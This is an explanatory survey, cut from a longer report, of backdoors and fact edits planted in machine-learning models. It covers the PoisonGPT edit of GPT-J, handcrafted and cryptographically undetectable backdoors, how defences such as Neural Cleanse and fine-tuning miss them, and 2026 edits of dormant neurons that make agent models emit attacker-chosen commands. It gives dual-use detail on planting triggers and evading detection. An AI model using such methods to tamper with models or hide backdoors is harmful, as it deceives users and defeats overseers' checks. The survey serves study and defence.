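Larger studies also found that the new fact is less well integrated than ROME's own scores suggest. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested whether related facts changed or stayed the same as they should after an edit, and found average accuracies of 38% to 66% across the models. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that ROME's success rate on one set of questions fell from 95.5% under the usual test to 58.5% under conditions closer to ordinary use.

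Sometimes a single edit does far more harm. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, applied ROME to GPT-J, the model Mithril used, and found 85 edits in CounterFact that each made it collapse. One edit outside that set, stating that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, made the model write nonsense. In the worst case, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 75.4% to 51.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Such collapses were rare, given the size of CounterFact, and Mithril's edit evidently didn't cause one.

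Yang and colleagues also found that a standard check for side effects could miss a model's collapse. The check, called locality, measures whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same. One ruined version of GPT-2 XL got a perfect locality score, while a version that still worked normally scored zero. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was much more reliable. It was 68 for the working version and 6,275 for the ruined one, and measuring it on 50 sentences was enough to screen for collapse.

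Researchers soon found ways to reduce the damage. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the damage to edits that change the weights more than necessary, and describes a correction that limits it while keeping over 94% of the editing performance. Youssef and colleagues cite improved versions of ROME that avoid the collapses, and conclude that side effects won't stop an attacker.

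The evidence conflicts on how many facts someone can change in a model before its performance visibly drops. The LessWrong essay puts ROME's limit at about ten edits. But when Yang and colleagues made 107 ordinary edits in a row to Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, its score on the physical reasoning test only fell from 78.5% to 78.0%. With 107 edits of the kind that had caused collapses, it fell to 54.0%. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024), which used ToxiGen among its tests, found that with most methods a few dozen edits could make a model less safe. ToxiGen might therefore have detected a larger number of edits, even though it missed Mithril's single one.

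How far an edit's effects spread also depends on its content. Youssef and colleagues describe experiments in which editing one sexist sentence into Llama 3 made its answers more biased in most other categories, including ones unrelated to gender. In other experiments, editing in a single unethical answer weakened the model's safety training on other topics. An attacker has a better chance of containing the effects of one dry factual error than those of a prejudice.

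### What Mithril was selling, and the replies

Mithril was promoting a product, and Huynh and Hardouin end with an invitation to join the waiting list for AICert, a tool meant to prove cryptographically which data and code produced a model. They argue that publishing the data and code isn't enough, because randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to retrain a model and get exactly the same weights. They also warn that a state could use edited models to spread misinformation widely enough to end up "shaking entire democracies".

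The company's chief executive, Daniel Huynh, described the actual model in much milder terms when Vice asked about it. He thought that the people who downloaded it probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it, that few would have left out the "h" by accident, and that the consequences were minor. GPT-J was not a powerful model even then, and only one fact had changed. Mithril had been in touch with Hugging Face beforehand but hadn't said it would upload the model. Huynh conceded that more coordination would have been useful.

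Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Vice that deliberately deceptive content broke the site's rules and that its procedures already limited how far such a model could spread. She pointed out that Mithril's framing served as an advertisement. She said the stunt showed how opaque training data are, and she called for open documentation verifiably linked to the model. But she agreed that current ways of examining models could miss critical aspects of their behaviour.

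Neither side's remedy fits the case closely. EleutherAI had already published GPT-J's training data, and the edit didn't touch that data, so more openness about data would not have helped. A proof of how the model was trained would have exposed the edit, but so would a simpler check, such as a signature showing that the file was the one EleutherAI released. Either would have worked only if users had checked it against the right publisher. A proof of training is worth having when users don't trust the publisher itself.

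Youssef and colleagues also argue that editing adds a new danger, even though models already make mistakes and show bias. They say that many detection methods rely on systematic patterns, which a narrow edit may not produce, and that users who notice a wrong answer are likely to dismiss it as an ordinary AI error. PoisonGPT's wrong answer, Gagarin, is one that a weak model might give without being edited.

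### Edited models in real use

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of criminals or a state distributing a model with edited facts. The malicious uses that Youssef and colleagues list are all research demonstrations. PromptRiskDB's *PoisonGPT*, which reproduces the entry in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classes PoisonGPT as an exercise. It is sometimes cited as a real attack, however, as in AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, which uses it as evidence that such tampering has "already happened in the wild". In another demonstration, recorded in PromptRiskDB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, a researcher used a public editing tool to put false facts into a version of Llama 2.

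Impersonation, by contrast, has become a common way for criminals to spread ordinary malware. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a repository that posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter model in May 2026 and installed a program that steals passwords. It copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* reports that the repository became the site's top trending one within 18 hours, with over 240,000 downloads and 667 likes, most of them from automated accounts.

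In the autumn, the firm Pluto Security found 31 repositories that posed as small versions of Qwen2, a Chinese open-weight model. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* that the repositories installed hidden cryptocurrency miners and, in some cases, gave the attacker remote access. The most popular one had 28,412 downloads and contained no model. The researchers warned that download counts overstate the number of victims, but these counts are hundreds of times higher than PoisonGPT's. Criminals who can run their own programs on a victim's machine have little reason to plant false facts in a model.

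The absence of known cases is weak evidence, however, because hardly anyone has looked. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site in late November 2026. The scan found five malicious models, which relied on altered chat templates and, in two cases, a Windows program hidden after the weights. It examined templates and extra data at the end of files, so it would have missed an edit like Mithril's. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) still described its research as groundwork for a practical scanner.

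In the laboratory, researchers have trained classifiers to recognise edited facts from a model's internal states and output probabilities. But *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that these classifiers must be trained for each editing method and don't transfer well to unfamiliar ones. It also found that changes to weights are hard to reverse without the original model. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) describes a technique that might help people who don't have the original. It detects edited knowledge and recovers what was there before by changing how the software splits text into word fragments. If this works reliably, the old fact is still in the model after an edit like Mithril's.

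## Handcrafted backdoors, 2021: changing a classifier without training it

Unlike PoisonGPT's false answer, which anyone could get by asking the right question, a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. Most early research assumed that a model had to learn a backdoor from poisoned training data. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) showed that an attacker could instead write one directly into the weights of a trained image classifier. In the paper's tests, the altered classifiers gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer for at least 96% of images with the trigger, and their accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most three percentage points.

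### Earlier backdoors

In the usual attack, someone adds a small pattern to some of the training images and labels them all as the same class. The model then learns to connect the pattern with that class. Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, cite a model trained this way that misread over 90% of street signs that had a sticker on them and performed normally otherwise.

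Before Hong and colleagues' paper, Dumford and Scheirer had planted backdoors in a face-recognition network by changing its weights at random, testing each version and keeping the best, so Hong and colleagues aren't quite right that poisoning had been the only way to insert one. Dumford and Scheirer wanted the network to accept an impostor's face as that of a particular authorised person. They succeeded with 15% of the 150 pairs of impostor and target they tried. They counted a pair as a success if the network accepted the impostor at least 40% of the time and its accuracy on other faces stayed within 1.5 points of the original. A couple of hundred attempts on one pair took 12 to 18 hours.

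Garg and Goel (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, made very small changes to the weights of image and language models, using the same kind of step-by-step optimisation that developers use in training. The 2021 attack was therefore early but not the first. It was far more reliable than random search and didn't involve retraining the model.

### Who could do it

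The paper's main scenario is outsourced training. A customer sends data and instructions to a company that trains models, and the company sends back a tampered one. In the second scenario, the attacker downloads a public model, edits it and uploads the result, as Mithril later did with GPT-J. In the third, an insider edits a model that their employer already uses.

In each case the attacker has write access to the whole checkpoint but doesn't need the training data. Hong and colleagues used between 50 and 250 ordinary images of the kind anyone could collect online. Editing took a few minutes for the simpler networks and about an hour for the most complex one. On one set of photographs, 50 images were enough for a 100% success rate, whereas poisoning needed at least 1,000 doctored training images to do about as well.

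The attacker chooses a pattern Δ as the trigger and a class that every triggered image should receive. A mask *m* has the value 1 at each pixel the pattern covers and 0 everywhere else. Adding the trigger to an image *x* gives

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *m*Δ

The pattern replaces the pixels it covers and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The attack succeeds if the classifier puts *x*′ in the chosen class, whatever *x* shows. The triggers in the study were a small square, a checkerboard, a patch of random pixels and a watermark.

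### How a neuron can respond to a trigger

A single neuron can test a simple condition. For example, a neuron might have two inputs, each of which is 1 if a certain mark is in the image and 0 if it isn't. Both weights are 1 and the bias is −1. If both marks are there, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the neuron outputs 1. If only one is there, the sum is 0, and if neither is, the sum is −1. The neuron outputs 0 in both cases, so it works as a logical "and". Hong and colleagues showed that single neurons can also work as "or" and "not", and these three operations together can express any yes-or-no condition.

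The neuron's output then has to affect the answer. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Suppose a picture of a seven scores 8 for "seven" and 2 for "zero", and someone connects the neuron to the score for "zero" with a weight of 10. When both marks are present, "zero" gets 10 extra points and wins by 12 to 8. Otherwise the neuron adds nothing and the model still answers "seven", so the backdoor can leave performance on clean images almost unchanged.

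A trained network is more complicated than this example. Its neurons are already used for the original task, and their inputs are not just ones and zeros. Ordinary images can partly resemble the trigger, and changing a neuron that matters for the original task lowers accuracy. The attack used a small share of the network's neurons to build a path from the trigger to the chosen class, and kept that path largely separate from the original task. The name "handcrafted" is slightly misleading, because a program calculated the changes. For the photographs and faces, the program also searched for a trigger that suited the network, so the attacker could not use just any pattern.

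### What the tests showed

Hong and colleagues presented the final version at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in 2022. It covers four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a collection of public figures' faces. The ranges in the table span the results for the different triggers.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy before | Clean performance after | Attack success rate |
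|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97% | 94–95% | 100% |
| Fully connected, SVHN | 81% | 80–81% | 96–100% |
| Convolutional, SVHN | 89% | 86–88% | 99–100% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 92% | 91% | 96–100% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Inception-ResNet, faces | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Poisoned models that Hong and colleagues built for comparison had similar success rates, from 93% to 100%. Editing the weights was therefore about as effective as poisoning and needed far fewer images.

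Anyone who knew the original score could see the largest losses. On the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a fall from 97% to 94% is about ten times the standard error of the difference. But a customer who outsourced the training never sees the original model and would take 94% to be the model's normal accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and the faces, the change was one point or less.

### Why the defences of the time struggled

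Many early defences looked for poisoned examples in the training data, or limited how much a model could learn from them. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *DEEPSWEEP* that the first approach fails when the defender has only the finished model, especially if someone has changed its neurons directly. An edited model may have been trained on clean data, with no poisoned examples for either approach to find or counter.

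Other defences examined the finished model. The best known, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small patch that makes the model assign nearly every image to the same class. If one exists, it is probably the trigger. Qiu and colleagues criticised this method and similar ones for assuming that the trigger was small and simple and that the model assigned all triggered images to one class. These assumptions fitted the poisoning attacks of the time, but an attacker doesn't have to design a backdoor that meets them.

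Hong and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on MNIST models, the kind for which its developers had reported their best results. For some of the edited models, it flagged the model in at most 10% of runs, although the backdoors worked more than 98% of the time. A newer detector, which needed no sample data, also failed to flag edited CIFAR-10 models.

"Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks" argues that training on poisoned examples creates a strong and broad link between the trigger and the chosen class. A defender can find such a link by changing an image little by little and watching where the model's answers drift. Editing the weights directly can produce a much narrower response, which this search tends to miss. In one experiment on images of house numbers, triggers reconstructed from poisoned models worked about 97% of the time, and those from edited models about 19%. This supports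 the explanation for simple, fully connected networks, but with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the reconstructed triggers rarely worked for either kind of model.

Looking at the weights directly didn't help much either, because the weights in each layer of the edited models roughly followed a bell curve, as they do in a clean model. Adding random noise to all the weights to try to disrupt the backdoor left its success rate at 98% or more, even when the noise lowered the model's accuracy by 5%.

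Two defences try to remove a backdoor without finding it first. Fine-tuning trains the model further on clean data. After five passes through the test images, the backdoors in the edited models still had success rates of 88% to 100%. Fine-pruning first removes parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary images, on the theory that those parts are likely to contain the backdoor. It left success rates of 81% to 96%. The edited models resisted fine-pruning better than poisoned models did on house numbers but worse on CIFAR-10, where their success rates were 5 to 17 percentage points lower.

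All these results are for attackers who knew the defences and had prepared for them, so they are little guide to how often the same defences would catch someone less careful. They also leave out some defences, such as STRIP, another early one, which checks inputs while the model is in use. It blends each incoming image with an unrelated one and flags the input as suspicious if the model's answer stays the same, because a trigger can dominate whatever else is in the picture. In principle, this works however the backdoor got into the model, though Qiu and colleagues warn that it can fail if the second image covers the trigger.

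### What a defender could still do

Hong and colleagues concede that fine-tuning always works as a defense if it goes on long enough, because the defender is then in effect training the model from scratch. The customer outsourced the training to avoid that expense.

A defender could also combine fine-tuning with a test that measures how sharply a model's error changes when its weights change slightly, both on ordinary images and on images with the trigger. If both values are large and similar, the model probably has a backdoor. Fine-tuning the edited models first sometimes lowered the value for triggered images but usually raised it, which could make the test more effective. The defender must already know the trigger to run the test, which limits its use for finding unknown backdoors.

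A defender might have to run nearly all the detection methods on a list before one flagged the model. Most are slow, and each can produce false alarms. Hong and colleagues argue that a customer with enough computing power to do this would have trained the model in-house.

They therefore suggest that the training company could supply a cryptographic proof that it had followed the customer's instructions exactly. They acknowledge that a training run is hard to reproduce exactly, an obstacle Mithril also pointed out later. They also suggest that developers could build models in which every connection has a purpose people can understand. But a connection with a useful purpose may also have a harmful one, and if people understood a model line by line, they could write an ordinary program instead.

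Hong and colleagues believe that no defence can stop every backdoor, but that for any single backdoored network, some defence exists that would detect it. They compare the task to searching a compiled program for malicious code, and note that proving properties of neural networks is computationally very hard in general. These are reasons to doubt that a universal scanner is possible, but they don't prove that it isn't. A problem can be intractable in the worst case and still be manageable for most of the models people use. Cryptographers took up the question of provably undetectable backdoors in 2022.

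The pessimism also applies mainly to outsourced training, where the customer has no clean copy. If the attacker has edited a public model, anyone can compare the file with the original. For a model already in use, Dumford and Scheirer had proposed periodically hashing the file and comparing the result with a stored value. This would expose an insider's edit however well it was hidden among the weights, unless the insider also controlled the machine running the check.

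### Small classifiers and their legacy

The models in the study were tiny by 2026 standards, and three of the four datasets had only ten classes. The attacker only had to change which class the model chose from a short list, whereas a backdoor in a language model may have to produce a whole sequence of words. The success rates therefore can't be carried over to language models. The study's lasting finding is that a backdoor need not leave the traces of poisoned training.

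Researchers working on defences were slow to take handcrafted backdoors into account. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 in *SoK*. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 58% had been tested against an attacker who knew the defence. The five attacks researchers used most often dated from 2021 or earlier.

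Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, using five poisoning attacks. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, only one defence, Metasift, both stopped the backdoors and preserved the model's accuracy. Metasift works on the training data before training begins, so it would not help against someone who edits the finished weights.

Researchers returned to the question in 2026, this time for large language models. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) edited models that operate computers in *Lazare, veni foras*. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents edit models that process both images and text.

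## Undetectable backdoors, 2022: what cryptography proves

Hong and colleagues showed that the defences they tried missed their backdoors, but a later defence might have detected them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to rule out such a defence for certain backdoors. Its theorem about testers who can only query a model applies to any classifier, but its theorems about testers who can read every weight apply only to a few simple training methods. All these theorems depend on unproven assumptions that computers can't solve certain mathematical problems quickly.

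"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays a company called Snoogle to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model's accuracy on its own records and finds nothing wrong. Snoogle then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells them how to alter a few details of an application so that the model always approves it.

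### The definition

The definition compares two ways of producing a model. Honest training gives a clean model *h*, and the attacker's procedure gives a backdoored model *h*′ along with a secret backdoor key. Both procedures involve random choices, so each produces different weights every time. A test *A* examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges that someone has tampered with it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

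|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h*′) = 1]| is negligible

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a number that plays the same role as the length of a cryptographic key. A difference is negligible if, as *n* grows, it eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*² and so on for every fixed power of *n*. An efficient test that flags 30% of clean models must therefore also flag almost exactly 30% of backdoored ones, so its result is almost no help in telling them apart.

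Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor can't noticeably lower the model's accuracy on clean inputs. For the same reason, inputs that trigger the backdoor must be extremely rare in ordinary data.

The tester in this definition knows how honest training works but has no clean copy of the model for comparison. If users can still get the original, the theorems therefore don't guarantee that edits to a published checkpoint, such as Mithril's edit of GPT-J, will go undetected.

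### A backdoor that checks signatures

A digital signature is a number that shows who approved a message. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

The attacker builds the backdoor by adding a component that runs alongside a finished classifier. The component reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. On almost every ordinary input the signature is invalid, and the component leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. If the signature is valid, the component replaces the answer with the one the attacker wants. Snoogle could hide the signature in details that nobody examines closely, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

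The proof is that the two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found a difference would have forged a signature. Reading the weights doesn't help the tester find such an input, because the weights contain only the public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. The trigger patterns in Hong and colleagues' study lacked this property, since anyone who saw one could copy it.

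A simpler version of the backdoor, which uses a secret checksum instead of a signature, illustrates how unlikely a tester is to find the backdoor by chance. If the checksum has 100 bits, a random input has a 1 in 2^100 chance of matching it, or about 1 in 10^30. A tester would need to try about 4 × 10^30 random inputs for a 95% chance of finding a match.

The signature backdoor is a form of direct tampering. The attacker needs write access to the finished model but not the training data or any control over training. The weakness is that Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the components the backdoor adds, and they concede that someone inspecting the model may be able to detect it. Extra neurons or layers would also make the checkpoint differ from the architecture its publisher describes. The researchers sketch a version that needs only four layers and looks more like an ordinary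 network, but they couldn't prove that an inspector would miss it.

Fine-tuning usually leaves this backdoor intact. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the model's error. On inputs without a valid signature, small changes to the checking component's weights don't affect the answer, so training leaves those weights as they are.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can protect a whole network in this way by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing a single weight can alter at most one of the three votes, so fine-tuning calculates an adjustment of zero for every weight. Hong and colleagues had written that fine-tuning always works if it goes on long enough, and this network is a counterexample. However, a customer who tried to fine-tune it would probably become suspicious when nothing changed.

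### A backdoor in the random numbers

The stronger theorem concerns Random Fourier Features, a training method from 2007 for networks with one hidden layer. The weights of the hidden layer are random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and training never changes them. It sets only the weights of the output layer. For an input *x*, the classifier computes

*h*(*x*) = sign of Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*))

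Here *gᵢ* is the list of random weights for neuron *i*, *gᵢ* · *x* is the weighted sum of its inputs, *bᵢ* is a random shift and *wᵢ* is the trained output weight. A positive total might mean "approve" and a negative one "refuse".

The attacker changes only how the random weights are drawn. The backdoor key is a secret list of numbers, *s*, and the attacker chooses each *gᵢ* so that *gᵢ* · *s* is very close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. Otherwise the weights look like ordinary draws from the bell curve. Cryptographers call these "Gaussian pancakes" because the points lie in thin parallel layers. Someone can see the layers only by looking along the right direction, out of a huge number of possible ones.

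To use the backdoor, the attacker adds *s* to the input. Each weighted sum then shifts by a half-integer, which turns the cosine's angle by an odd number of half-turns and reverses the cosine's sign. Suppose three neurons contribute 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3, for a total of 0.6. With *s* added, they contribute −0.4, 0.1 and −0.3, so the total becomes −0.6 and the answer flips.

The proof shows that a detector could be used to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Given a set of numbers that came either from a bell curve or from the pancakes, someone could use them as the hidden layer, train the output layer as usual and run the detector on the result to find out where the numbers came from. Telling the two sources apart is the problem known as CLWE. *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) proved that solving it is at least as hard for a quantum computer as certain problems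 about lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in many dimensions. One of those problems is to estimate the shortest distance between two points in a lattice. If no efficient quantum algorithm can do this for every lattice, no efficient test can detect the backdoor.

The attacker in this case runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random number generator. Hong and colleagues, like Mithril, proposed guarding against tampering with a cryptographic proof that the company trained the model as instructed. To prevent this attack, the proof would have to cover the random numbers too. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply them, or that several servers could generate them jointly, provided at least one server is honest.

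Someone who can only write to a finished checkpoint can't easily use this backdoor, because replacing the hidden layer would make the trained output layer useless and the attacker would have to retrain it. The attack therefore suits a dishonest training company, or an insider who can change the starting weights before training begins.

This backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can get the key by subtracting one from the other. Making the trigger smaller also makes it less secure. For an input of *d* numbers, the theorem allows a trigger that changes only about *d*^(1/*c*) of them, where *c* is any fixed whole number. With 10,000 numbers and *c* = 4, this is ten. But the proof then relies on lattice problems in ten dimensions being hard, and an ordinary computer solves these easily. The guarantee concerns what happens as networks grow,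 and doesn't show that a backdoor in a particular small network would escape detection.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for networks whose neurons turn negative sums into zero. In the backdoored network, the random weights vary slightly too much along one secret direction. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input makes the neurons' sums spread more widely around zero. Because negative sums become zero, the average output is about 0.4 times the spread. If the spread doubles from 1 to 2, the average rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and can cross a threshold of 0.6. This backdoor can push the answer only one way. The proof uses a different assumption, called planted clique.

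The random-feature theorem also holds when the output layer is trained to resist small malicious changes to inputs. The backdoored model looks exactly like a robust one, yet anyone with the key can flip its answer on any input. This is a serious obstacle to certifying that a model from an untrusted trainer is robust.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if no test can find a backdoor, a user may be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed smoothing, in which the user adds different random noise to many copies of an input and averages the model's answers. The average can't change much when the input changes only a little, so a small trigger loses its effect. But the user has to know roughly how large the trigger could be, because adding more noise stops larger triggers but also makes the answers less accurate, until the model becomes useless.

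*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents defences based on random self-reducibility, which means working out the answer to one question from the answers to random ones. The simplest case is a rule that multiplies its input by 3. Suppose a model applies this rule correctly to almost every input, but an attacker has planted a wrong answer for 7. To avoid giving the model 7, the user picks a random number, say 20, and enters 27 and 20 instead. The model returns 81 and 60, and the difference, 21, is the correct answer for 7.

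Defences of this kind use only the model's answers, so they work however well someone has hidden the backdoor in the weights. But they work only if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. The method that removes all backdoors from a model requires the correct answers to be close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one made up mostly of a few simple wave patterns. There is no reason to expect the correct answers to people's chatbot questions to meet this condition.

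### Larger networks and language models

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons why the weight-inspection theorems don't apply to the models people use. The theorems cover only networks with a single hidden layer, and in a deeper network the attacker's signal would have to persist through every later layer. They also require the clean weights to come from a known random distribution. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of a trained language model's weights, so it isn't clear what a tampered model's weights would have to match.

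In 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues got around this with indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the attacker converts a neural network into a circuit of simple logical operations, builds in a backdoor with cryptographic components and converts the result back into a network. Kalavasis and colleagues extended the idea to language models.

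Obfuscation alone isn't enough, as Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out in 2022. Its basic guarantee covers only models that give the same outputs, and a clean model and a backdoored one differ on triggered inputs, so the cryptographic components have to provide the missing protection. The comparison is also between two obfuscated networks. An inspector who expected an ordinary trained network would immediately see that it wasn't one. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* still describes obfuscation as impractical.

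*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* applies the cryptographic approach to convolutional networks, which process images, and to transformers, the design behind most language models. It also notes that earlier work compiled cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights but did not fully hide them from someone who could read the weights.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) aims for a stronger kind of concealment. If a backdoor is statistically undetectable, clean and tampered models come from almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help a tester tell them apart. The construction plants a secret in a table of random numbers, then extends this to networks with many layers. The backdoor would stay hidden even if someone found a fast algorithm for lattice problems.

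### Do the assumptions still hold?

As of early December 2026, nobody has refuted the assumptions behind the 2022 theorems, although AI systems have broken related ones.

The signature backdoor requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Anyone who has one can build a secure signature scheme from it. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers, were unaffected. If a particular signature scheme is broken, backdoors built with it may become detectable, but the theorem still holds as long as some other scheme is secure.

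The random-feature backdoor depends on lattice problems, which came under more direct attack. In November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that these have algebraic properties that generic lattices lack and that make cryptography more efficient. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that two important structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, though the algorithm is too slow to use in practice.

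The 2022 theorem assumes only that the problems are hard for lattices in general, so a fast method for a special kind of lattice doesn't contradict it. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for these lattices.

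In August, Simon (2026) claimed in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* to have an algorithm that would solve the general lattice problems efficiently, which would have refuted the assumption completely. Within days fprox, a blogger who is not a cryptographer, reported in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (2026) that the paper seemed to contain critical errors. Simon revised the paper in October, but at the end of November CIRG still thought the evidence favoured the security of unstructured lattices.

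Planted clique, the assumption behind the other weight-inspection theorem, concerns hidden groups in random networks. If a coin toss decides whether each pair among a million people are friends, the largest group in which everyone is friends with everyone else will almost certainly have fewer than 40 members. Suppose someone then secretly picks 200 people and makes them all friends. That group is far too large to be an accident, but no known efficient method can detect such groups in general when they are much smaller than the square root of the population, here 1,000. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) confirms that this was still the case in September, after decades of attempts.

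In October OpenAI's model refuted another famous conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which set a high minimum on the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles. The 2022 theorems don't use it, and the refutation has had little practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is no better than trying every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

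### Edits without a proof

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, an attacker can build some backdoors that no efficient test of a given kind will find. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under those assumptions is too broad, because the proof doesn't cover other backdoors.

None of the edits in the earlier cases has such a proof. Hong and colleagues said that their handcrafted backdoors introduced no artefacts, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that Hong's team didn't define this or connect it to a hard problem. Goldwasser and colleagues think some of these backdoors may still meet the formal definition, but nobody has shown that they do.

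They were more doubtful about data poisoning, because statistical methods can often detect the traces it leaves. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title. When an edit is found by ordinary optimisation or trial and error, failing to detect it might only mean that nobody has tried the right test, so evidence that it is hard to detect has to come from measured detection rates.

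## Lazarus and TrojanMaxxing, 2026: small edits to large models

Hong and colleagues planted their handcrafted backdoors in small image classifiers. In November 2026 two teams published weight edits that put backdoors in much larger models, including ones that run commands on a user's computer. Zeng and colleagues, at Microsoft, developed Lazarus, which changes six or seven neurons in language models with 8 to 31 billion weights. When a trigger appears, the edited model writes a command that the attacker chose in advance, and the software around the model would then run it. Dabholkar and colleagues, at Purdue and Stony Brook universities, developed TrojanMaxxing, in which AI agents do the editing. It put backdoors in models that process images and text together, for less than $30 a model.

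### Neurons with almost no effect

Some neurons in a trained language model output almost nothing on ordinary text, and removing them barely changes the model's predictions. Zeng and colleagues call these neurons dormant. Their paper's title begins with "Lazare, veni foras", Latin for "Lazarus, come forth".

A neuron influences the answer only through its output, which the model multiplies by further weights. If the output is 0, the neuron contributes 0 whether such a weight is 0.3 or 30. An attacker can therefore repurpose a dormant neuron, and the model works as before as long as the neuron's output stays 0 on ordinary text. Some researchers had expected this kind of redundancy to protect large models from bit flips, but it also leaves room for a backdoor.

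The edit is tiny compared with the model. Each neuron in the layer that the Microsoft team edited has three lists of weights. In models with about 8 billion weights, such a list typically has 4,096 numbers, so seven neurons would have

7 × 3 × 4,096 = 86,016 weights

or about 0.001% of the total. At two bytes each, they take up 172 kilobytes of a 16-gigabyte file. The edit that made GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon may have changed tens of millions of weights, although its purpose was to alter only one answer.

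Fine-pruning, one of the defences that Hong and colleagues tried, removes inactive neurons like these, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test whether pruning removes the backdoor.

### The tests on three agent models

An agent works in a loop in which the model writes text, a program runs any command in that text, and the model reads the result. The trigger can therefore be in the user's request or in something the agent reads later, such as an error message. Zeng and colleagues tested both on three open-weight models: NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. In the main tests, the planted command only printed a harmless marker.

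They fitted each edit to example sessions, some with the trigger and some without. The table gives results for triggers in text the agent came across while working. Leakage is the share of sessions without the trigger in which the command appeared.

| Model | Neurons edited | Example sessions | Attack success rate | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0% |
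| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0% |
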